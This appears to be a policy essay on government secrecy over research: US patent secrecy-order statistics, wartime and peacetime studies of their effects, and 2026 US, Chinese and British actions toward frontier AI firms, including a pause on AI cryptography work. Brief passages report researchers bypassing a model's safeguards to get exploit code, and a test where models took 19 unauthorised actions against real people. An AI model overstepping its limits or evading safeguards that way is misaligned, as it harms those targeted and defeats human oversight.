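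The hydrogen bomb suggests the opposite. Five countries had one when the basic design became public in 1979. Since then, only India, in 1998, and North Korea, in 2016, have claimed a first test, and many experts doubt that India's test succeeded and that North Korea's first claim was true. The design is of little use to a country without a working fission bomb, so control of materials still limited who could take advantage of it.

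Secrecy therefore seems to have caused the longest delays when it protected the engineering details of making bomb material, and much shorter ones when it protected a basic idea. The weights of an AI model fit neither category, because a thief would get the product of the expensive plant as well as information about it, and could copy both for almost nothing.

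## What counts and statistical studies of secrecy orders show

The US patent office's yearly counts of secrecy orders include inventors who kept quiet as well as those who, like Davida and Nicolai, went to the press. The counts therefore show better than the case histories how often the government issues these orders and how long it keeps them in force.

The counts are by fiscal year, which ends on 30 September. Orders "in effect" are those in force on that day, regardless of age. "New" orders are those the office imposed during the year, not counting renewals, and "rescinded" orders are those it lifted. John Doe orders, which cover private inventions, are a subset of the new orders.

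| Fiscal year | In effect | New | Rescinded | John Doe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The figures up to 2024 are the patent office's own, from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Those for 2025 are second-hand. Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, gives the total and the John Doe count, and adds that he has never had a secrecy order come up in more than 25 years as a patent attorney. The counts of new and rescinded orders come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web article that has evidently been updated since that date. The figures are consistent, since the 2024 total of 6,471 plus 102 new orders minus 30 rescinded ones equals the 2025 total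 of 6,543.

### Who gets an order

The USPTO received about 475,000 new patent applications in fiscal 2025 (USPTO 2026). Roughly one in 4,700 led to a secrecy order, and one in 26,000 to a John Doe order. In 2024, about one in 1,300 led to a secrecy order of any kind.

IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) describes a court motion with some detail on the screening. About 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners do it, and they spend little more than two minutes on each application. The motion also puts the number of orders at about 50 a year, which is lower than the official count for every year since 2020. (The union was arguing that national security is a minor part of the office's work.)

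| New orders | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *By sponsor* | | | | | |
| Navy | 33 | 41 | 70 | 55 | 168 |
| Air Force | 4 | 7 | 6 | 43 | 113 |
| Army | 2 | 9 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Defense Technology Security Administration | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 46 |
| Department of Energy | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| NSA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| NASA, DARPA and foreign origin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
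| *By type* | | | | | |
| Type I (export-controlled) | 34 | 36 | 56 | 84 | 145 |
| Type II (classified) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 103 |
| Type III (general) | 4 | 21 | 26 | 26 | 102 |
| Orders from outside the Pentagon | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The Navy sponsored more than half of the 674 new orders in these five years. The NSA, which was behind the Davida and Nicolai orders, sponsored two. The agency now hardly ever uses the patent office to influence private cryptography research, though it may do so in other ways.

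Private inventors have sometimes received a large share of new orders, even though most orders in force cover government-funded work. In 2018 they received 43 of 85, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and in 1991 they received 506 of 774. The recent numbers are therefore low because of how officials choose to use the law, and officials could use it more often.

The John Doe counts of 1 in 2022 and 0 in 2024 are oddly low compared with 29, 25 and 18 in the neighbouring years. Officials may have imposed almost no orders on private inventors in those two years, or somebody may have filled in the form differently. The table also shows that private inventors can receive the milder Type I order. In 2020 only 11 new orders were of other types, so at least ten of the 21 John Doe orders were Type I.

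### How long orders last

Agencies rescinded 111 secrecy orders from 2020 to 2025, or about 0.3 per cent of those in force each year. If every order had that chance of ending each year, the average order would last about 330 years.

That number shouldn't be taken literally, because rescissions come in bursts. The total fell from 5,909 in 1993 to 5,540 in 1994, so agencies must have lifted at least 369 orders that year, or 6 per cent. At that rate the average order would last about 16 years. But there has been no such burst recently, and in 2021 agencies lifted no orders. New orders minus rescissions account for every change in the total since 2020, which suggests that orders almost never lapse because an agency forgot to renew them.

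Few recipients ask for their secrecy orders to be lifted or loosened. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates that there will be about five petitions a year to rescind an order and 20 to modify one or permit disclosure. Even if all five succeeded, they would account for only a sixth of the rescissions in 2025. Contractors probably have little reason to object when their main customer wants the secrecy.

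Release may also come too late to matter commercially. The Federation of American Scientists asked the patent office whether inventors had since patented any of the 77 inventions released in 2018, and the office said it had no record of such patents.

### The jump in 2024

New secrecy orders nearly tripled in 2024, to 356. The 143 orders issued in 2011 were then the most in any year since 1998, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

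Growth in patenting does not explain the jump, since applications rose by 2 per cent in 2025 while new orders fell by 71 per cent. On the recorded figures, a campaign against private inventors does not explain it either, because there were no John Doe orders in 2024.

The Navy, the Air Force and the Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon's office for technology export controls, account for nearly all of the increase. Type II orders also rose from 8 to 103. Since these cover classified material whose owners already have security agreements, much of the jump probably came from defence contractors filing more secret applications or from officials clearing a backlog. The fall in 2025 suggests a backlog more than a lasting change of policy. Filing dates for the 2024 applications would settle this, but the table does not include them.

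It also has no breakdown by technology, so it cannot show whether AI contributed to the increase. The list of subjects that trigger a review doesn't help either because, as Nestor notes, the government has blacked out almost everything in the recent versions it has released. The last readable version, from 1971, includes inflatable boats and solar generators.

### Wartime orders as an experiment

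The government used secrecy orders on a much larger scale during the Second World War, when the patent office issued about 11,200 of them, on roughly one application in 25. Of the cryptography applications filed between 1939 and 1945 that eventually became patents, 45 per cent had been under an order.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses these orders to measure how secrecy affects invention. Any one of the four wartime agencies reviewing applications could impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift it, so most orders stayed in place until the patent office cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. An invention filed in 1940 might have been secret for five years, and a similar one filed in 1945 for only a few months.

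Gross found 8,475 of the orders in government archives and matched 6,353 of them to patents granted later, leaving out the Manhattan Project, whose patents stayed secret. The study mainly compares these with other patents of the same technical class and filing year. It also uses 13,131 patents that officials considered for secrecy but did not order kept secret. If official interest in a technology caused the effects, rather than secrecy, the effects should appear in these patents too.

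**Later patenting.** For firms with at least one secrecy order, Gross calculated the share of their wartime patent applications in each field that were placed under orders, then checked whether they patented in that field before and after the war. Relative to the early 1930s, a firm with all its applications under orders was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in the field in 1946–50 than a firm with hardly any. The gap was 40 points for firms without a wartime government research contract and 67 points for small firms. Gross detected no effect on firms that had such contracts. The overall gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s.

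Some of these firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets. Gross doubts that this explains much, because large firms would then have reacted most. Part of the post-war gap for small firms could also be a decline that began before any secrecy orders existed. The small firms that later had the highest secrecy rates were already 27 points less likely to patent in their fields in the late 1930s, although that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

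Gross measured follow-on invention by whether later patents cited the original. Among firms and inventors without research contracts, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable patents ever to be cited. Secret patents filed in 1945 were about 6 points more likely to be cited, presumably because officials picked important inventions. The 13-point difference is the estimated effect of the longer secrecy imposed on the 1940 filings, and it is large given that 86 per cent of patents received at least one citation. The missing citations would mostly have come from patents filed three or four years later, so secrecy seems to have prevented a round of improvements without making people forget the original invention.

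Gross detected no effect for contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, or for all patents combined. The result for non-contractors would be too large if officials had become more selective during the war, because the later secret patents would then have been better. Gross found little sign of this, as officials approved secrecy for about 25 per cent of the applications they considered in 1941 and 40 per cent in 1945. The patent office also did not print citations until 1947, so the citation data omit the earliest follow-on work. Gross got similar results by tracking new technical words in patent titles, though fewer than 100 of those words came from secret patents.

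**Commercial use.** Gross searched five editions of the chemical company Du Pont's product catalogue for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 per cent of the terms from patents that officials never considered for secrecy appeared in a typical edition. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 they appeared at about the same rate as the others. The evidence covers only one company, and others may have sold substitutes.

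Gross concludes that the secrecy orders kept technology out of public view. New words from the titles of secret patents, such as "radar" and "fission", became much more common in books and in other patents once the orders ended in 1945. Words from patents that officials had considered for secrecy but let through showed no such jump in books. The orders probably helped, but the government was also classifying its own research on the same subjects, and it released the Smyth Report in August 1945. Some of these words would therefore have surfaced that year even if patent secrecy had not changed. The test also covers only printed text, so it misses spying, which is how the Soviet Union learned about the bomb.

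### A peacetime study

de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied orders under the 1951 Act. They started with 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 whose secrecy orders had ended. Nobody can cite a secret patent, so they went back a step, to the older patents on which the secret inventions had built. They compared these with older patents that had led to an open invention instead, matching them on technical class, filing year, American or foreign ownership, and citations received up to the date of the order.

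The matched sample had 1,313 older patents linked to secret inventions and 3,176 linked to open ones. While an order was in force, the patents linked to secret inventions led to about 40 per cent fewer follow-on inventions than those linked to open ones. The shortfall continued after the order ended. A separate measure, based on similarity between patent texts, gave consistent results.

This broadly agrees with Gross and adds evidence from peacetime. But Gross compares long secrecy with short secrecy, while de Rassenfosse and colleagues compare secrecy with disclosure, so 13 points and 40 per cent are not estimates of the same quantity.

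The peacetime study may have missed research near a secret invention because that research was itself secret or because defence firms had stopped patenting it. The study found a similar decline among firms outside the defence industry, which makes this less likely. Matching still cannot rule out that officials knew something about a technology's prospects that is not in the patent records.

The secret inventions in the sample stayed under orders for 4.1 years on average, and most commonly for one year. The sample includes only orders that had ended, so these figures don't contradict the very low rescission rate. It excludes the thousands of orders that agencies keep renewing, which may do more damage, or hardly any if the technology is obsolete.

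In 2012 the patent office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to economically important inventions. Industry groups replied that this would discourage research or drive it away from the American patent system, and Gross's results for firms give this prediction some support.

### Why AI research would rarely appear in the counts

AI researchers seldom apply for a patent before they publish. They usually post a paper, or their company keeps the method secret, and in either case the patent office has nothing to screen. American law also lets inventors publish first and apply within a year, and Nestor argues that a 2013 change in patent law widened the exceptions for earlier disclosure. A secrecy order could therefore come after the method had already been published.

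Informal requests do not appear in any count. Xerox withheld Merkle's paper at the NSA's request in 1989, and the number of secrecy orders did not change. The same would be true if an AI company agreed to hold back a result, so officials could be restricting a good deal of private AI research in a year with no John Doe orders.

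## How governments have treated frontier AI companies in 2025 and 2026

The US government has dealt with frontier AI companies mostly through export rules, purchasing decisions and requests, none of which appear in the patent office's counts. Public documents record some of these actions, but the only evidence for others is what unnamed sources told journalists.

### From deregulation to the dispute over Mythos

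The Trump administration began by loosening controls. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the Biden administration's rule on exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, on the grounds that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). Thirteen months later, no export restriction covered the newest American models.

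In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy combines its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. The next month the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The order compares the project's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but this is a very light form of absorption because the companies keep their own laboratories and research plans.

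The Defense Department treated Anthropic much more harshly. In February 2026 it designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was not based on a credible threat and that the department was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism of the department's negotiating position, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Anthropic has brought more than one challenge, as Techdirt's *Pete Hegseth And His Department Of Unconstitutional Revenge Lose Again In California* (2026) notes, so this ruling may not settle the matter.

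The dispute was over how the military could use a finished product, so it is weak evidence about how governments will treat private research. It is better evidence that refusing a government can harm a company, even one that later wins in court.

While the Pentagon was excluding Anthropic, other parts of the government wanted more of its technology. In early April the company announced Mythos, a model it made available only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met White House officials on 17 April as they sought wider access to the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

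By 1 May the White House had told Anthropic that it opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites an unnamed official and gives computing power and security as the reasons. Anthropic did not deny that the White House had objected, but said on the record in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional parties with the government. Officials apparently wanted to expand their own access and limit other people's, although no order had yet given them a say in either.

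### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had been due to sign a 90-day version on 21 May but abruptly rejected it, according to a Politico report cited by the privacy association IAPP. The final text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out this procedure for frontier models:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, with other offices, develop a classified way to measure a model's cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
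2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides whether a particular model passes the threshold. A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building the model.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

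The 30 days come before the trusted partners receive the model, so the public could wait considerably longer than a month.

The order does not define the threshold, and developers cannot work it out themselves because the test is secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models and that the government publish criteria for trusted partners.

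Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that nothing in this section of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws.

Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which deals with using private models, whereas the order lets the government examine them. The memorandum tells the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also directs officials to help companies secure their data centres, which could include joint testing and research.

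### The Fable 5 directive

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few organisations doing defensive cybersecurity. Three days later it received a letter from the US government suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for all users.

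The government has not published the letter, though a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department most likely relied on its power under the Export Control Reform Act to write to a single company, according to Just Security. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to particular Chinese customers, but it had never sent one that covered every foreigner.

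Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

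If Anthropic is right, attackers could get elsewhere whatever the directive denied them. But the company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not given its own account.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company also promised government evaluators expanded early access to its models and safeguards, staff to work with them, and "a significant compute allocation". It said it would set up teams to work with the government on priorities they had in common. Anthropic said some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation and others were new.

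The suppression lasted 18 days and ended in some absorption. The directive also went further than a request, because it legally bound Anthropic over models it had developed privately. It did not stop Anthropic from publishing research, but as written it barred the company's foreign researchers from using its best models. This is the deemed-export problem on a much larger scale than a single controlled method.

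### Asking OpenAI first

Officials intervened before OpenAI released GPT-5.6. On 25 June Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, from one unnamed source, that two White House offices had asked the company to offer the model only to government-approved partners at first. OpenAI confirmed a day later that it was staggering the release at the administration's request, and customers would need government clearance, according to Fortune (2026). DW, citing Axios, reports that the White House cleared a wider launch in July after technical tests and talks with executives.

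OpenAI's restraint was voluntary, since nobody has reported a legal order, but it is hard to say how voluntary. Anthropic's two models were still under the export directive when OpenAI received the request, so OpenAI could see that refusing might lead to a similar directive.

Not all of the administration's allies approved. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting the best American models departed from the president's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

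### The secret framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and suggested edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through the final version with a group of AI companies.

Outsiders know about its contents from people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) takes this to mean the company's own employees.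 If so, the review interrupts work inside the laboratory as well as delaying a product. The published order mentions only "insider-risk" requirements, which could apply to government staff instead.

Critics objected to the arrangement's secrecy and its substance. Adam Thierer of R Street called it a "de facto licensing regime". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that it favours the large companies that have read the rules. The arrangement excludes open models, which may help smaller developers avoid delay, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that, as Nolan points out, worry Washington most.

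Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The White House science office soon released 132 pages. Almost every page was blanked out, and they revealed little beyond the involvement of two officials (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

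The government then declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Its letter of 30 October withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total, that the defendants had found under the narrowed request. But the government had to list what it was withholding, and the list is more informative than the blanked-out pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes three kinds of record:

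- A seven-page framework, dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May. The government cites this as its record of the legal authority for the framework.
- 28 messages to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, naming the trusted partners that could use a covered model before its release.

The 28 messages, sent over 12 weeks, are probably the best documentary evidence of how the system works. The first came five weeks before the framework's date, so officials were already deciding which customers could have a private company's product while they were still writing the rules. The government says it withheld the names because they come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted.

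Its other reasons are less consistent. In August an unnamed White House official defended the secrecy by saying officials would not "broadcast" things merely because they were unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In October the government withheld the framework partly under an exemption that applies only to properly classified information, so either part of it was classified from the start or officials classified it later. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

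### Did the government reject any models?

In December 2026 VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA sometimes slowed models that had not yet been released. He described this as something like "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or his sources.

Part of this may refer to cases that were already public. The government pulled back Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and delayed GPT-5.6, and three models are enough to count as "several". But their developers eventually released all three, at least to selected users, so an outright rejection would be new. It would also be hard to reconcile with an order that disclaims any preclearance requirement.

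Both can be true, though. An official can advise against a release without ordering anything, and a company that takes the advice has technically made its own decision. Since June, every company has also known that a letter from Commerce can take a model off the market the same day. The government could truthfully deny having a licensing system while getting much the same result through requests, such as the administration's request that companies pause AI code-breaking research. VandeHei's sentence has too little sourcing to prove that this has happened, but the documented events of June make it believable.

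### The Super Intelligence Force and Congress

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, because he oversees the intelligence agencies. The appointment puts an intelligence official, rather than a science or commerce official, in charge of the government's most prominent AI body, but it is little evidence of what the force will do.

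A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would instead put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Nolan quotes Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, as saying the work belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. Under the bill, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. While complying with the June directive, Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

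None of these bills had become law by early December. Such a law would give officials a firmer power of suppression than they have now. It would also force them to use that power where a judge could see it, so they might use it less often than they use requests.

### China and Britain

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but would not stop foreigners from using one through a website or app. Technology already made public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt. Other open-source exports would go through simplified licensing, so a laboratory would apparently still need permission to release a listed technology that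 wasn't already public.

The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. But until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Like American export law, the draft protects published work, and it treats online access much less strictly than the Fable 5 directive does.

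China also appears to restrict travel by people who work in AI. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. News reports soon afterwards said that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had handed in their passports. These accounts rest on unnamed sources. If they are right, the state was already trying to protect what the researchers knew, though it still let them work and publish.

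Britain has mainly paid for expertise. In 2023 it set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, to test advanced models. The institute has no power to block a release and depends on companies to cooperate, which they often do. Anthropic lists it among the groups that tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

In July 2026 the institute tested what Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do with internet access and important cyber safeguards turned off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute disclosed this itself and admitted that it did not fully understand the cause, according to Nolan. Few governments could have run this test. The United States has a civilian counterpart to the institute in the Commerce Department, but the June order gives the decision about covered models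 to the NSA.

Like absorption, the British approach gives the government privileged access, but ministers do not direct the companies' research. The approach also depends on American permission. The Fable 5 directive covered all foreign nationals, which on its face included British government testers. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

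### Which way the moves lean

| Move | Best public evidence | Place on the range |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on exporting weights, 2025 | Published rule | Suppression, then liberalisation |
| Genesis Mission | Published order and agreements | Light absorption |
| Supply-chain label on Anthropic | Court ruling | Pressure on a supplier, not on research |
| Objection to wider Mythos access | Unnamed official | Informal request |
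| Executive Order 14409 | Published order, secret framework | Light absorption |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive | Anthropic's statements, confirmed in part by an official | Suppression, then more absorption |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's confirmation | Voluntary restraint |
| Rejection of other models | One report without named sources | Suppression in effect, if true |
| China's draft export list | Published draft | Suppression of some exports |
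| China's travel limits | Unnamed sources | Control of researchers |
| British testing institute | Companies' and the institute's own accounts | Access without direction |

The American moves lean towards absorption, even without the anonymous reports. Officials have repeatedly sought to see models first, choose who else gets them, and use the companies' staff and computers. The government briefly used outright suppression, on products. Apart from the pause in code-breaking work, no documented American move in these two years kept a company from publishing a paper.

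The US government has far less control over frontier AI companies than it had over the Manhattan Project. It influences when companies release their models and who can use them, but so far there is little sign that it decides what they research.

That pattern could partly reflect what outsiders can notice. Millions of people can tell when a model disappears from the market, but a company could drop an experiment after a phone call and hardly anyone would know. Anthropic announced the June directive within hours, much as Davida and Nicolai went to the press about their secrecy orders. A company that wanted to stay on good terms with its regulator might have said nothing.

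Observers also do not know the NSA's threshold, how many models it has tested, or how often a developer has ignored its advice. Protect Democracy's lawsuit may not reveal much of this, because the defendants are the Commerce and Treasury Departments and two White House offices. A win would not require the NSA to hand over its own records.

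## The 2026 pause on AI cryptography research

In the second half of 2026, AI companies found weaknesses in several encryption methods. They published some of these findings and withheld others, and the US government reportedly asked them to stop looking for more weaknesses. This episode is the most direct test so far of how a state responds when private AI research worries it. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed sources, and the story was still developing on 7 December.

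### HAWK and the lattice papers

Anthropic's published findings concern post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could solve some mathematical problems, including the factoring problem behind RSA, far faster than ordinary machines, but nobody has built one.

On 28 July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. According to the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its Mythos Preview model worked with one researcher for 60 hours, and the work cost about $100,000. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength in bits, which cuts an attacker's work by far more than half. HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored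 With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

The decision to publish was easy. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the paper endangered no one's messages, and it may have kept a weak method out of a federal standard.

The research Anthropic published on 30 November was more sensitive. It concerns lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions and underlies much of the new post-quantum encryption. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), Anthropic showed the results to the US government and a panel of outside cryptographers before publishing them. The company wrote that the results have no practical consequences for today's security systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

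Outside experts agreed that the danger was remote. The cryptographer Goldwasser wrote that the attack would need quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). The US standards agency, NIST (2026), assessed the results and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

Anthropic's procedure resembled the voluntary review that the NSA ran in the 1980s, except that independent cryptographers also saw the work early. Nobody has reported that officials tried to stop the papers.

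### The findings that the companies withheld

Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the other findings, which concern encryption that people already rely on, in their joint statement. The companies refuse to give exact dates. VandeHei, citing no named sources, writes that the private conversations began in the summer and that Google also reported progress, though less.

*The New York Times* reported on 3 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). Three days later, Reuters reported that the NSA had also asked Google to pause and described rules the agency was considering, in a story reprinted as Geo News' *US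 NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Companies start telling the government about their progress | VandeHei, no named source |
| October | Anthropic's work enters a "holding pattern" | One of Reuters' two unnamed sources |
| November | Google's cryptography research comes almost to a standstill | Reuters' two unnamed sources |
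| By 30 November | OpenAI pauses work on possible breakthroughs | The Information, as Reuters cites it |
| 2 December | US agencies warn the public | Agency notices |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm the discoveries | Company statement |
| 6 December | Reuters reports the proposed rules | Two unnamed sources |

None of the three companies has publicly confirmed a pause, and the NSA did not answer Reuters' questions. The best evidence on the record is a podcast interview broadcast on 6 December, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "who sees what when" in this research was a decision that the government "correctly has decided they get to make". His remark comes close to confirming that officials had stepped in, but it does not show what they asked for.

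Accounts also differ on how firmly they intervened. Reuters describes a request, while the security expert Soghoian (2026), citing the same Reuters story in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that the NSA has "already shut down" the research. Reuters' wording is safer to rely on because nobody has reported an order. But Anthropic had reason to take a request seriously, since it had lost two products because of a government letter in June.

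The pause can't have stopped everything, since Anthropic published its lattice papers during it. Perhaps the company had finished that research earlier, or perhaps the NSA cared only about encryption now in use. The reported request for a small, coordinated team also suggests that the agency wanted the companies to suppress most of the research and let the agency absorb the rest.

### Conflicting warnings

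On 2 December the NSA (2026) told the owners of systems that hold classified information to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that the companies' discoveries, alongside quantum computing, presented "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA (2026) wrote in a joint statement with two other offices that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography.

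Both statements can be true, because a weakness may take years of further work, or a vast amount of computing, to exploit. Switching also takes years, so it makes sense to start long before anyone can exploit the weakness. Officials did not name the affected methods in either document, so readers had to work this out for themselves.

Many people drew more alarming conclusions. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that an unnamed US official then reassured the public that "Bank accounts are not being drained". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal". It also quotes British officials, who confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat".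 Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

Some of this disagreement may be about the word "broken". Cryptographers often call a method broken when someone finds an attack that takes less work than its designers promised, even if no existing computer could carry it out. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one widely used method was broken, and pointed out that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. If the source meant it in the cryptographers' sense, the claim is consistent with VandeHei's report that the companies had not yet cracked encryption.

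The official advice may also have given away part of the secret. NSA guidance told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods, and Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, used the list to infer what kind of encryption the discovery affected. He may be wrong. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not say any listed method was weaker than before, and that it had not approved any of them for national security systems anyway. But foreign intelligence agencies can read the same list, so officials can hardly advise operators on what to replace first without also showing attackers which methods to study.

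Few people outside the companies and the government could check any of this. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to more information if they speak. The public had to trust that the danger was real, though two companies with their own cryptographers had confirmed that the weaknesses existed.

### The rules under discussion

Reuters' sources describe three proposals that the NSA has shared with AI companies. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings in AI code-breaking. Companies would also limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption.

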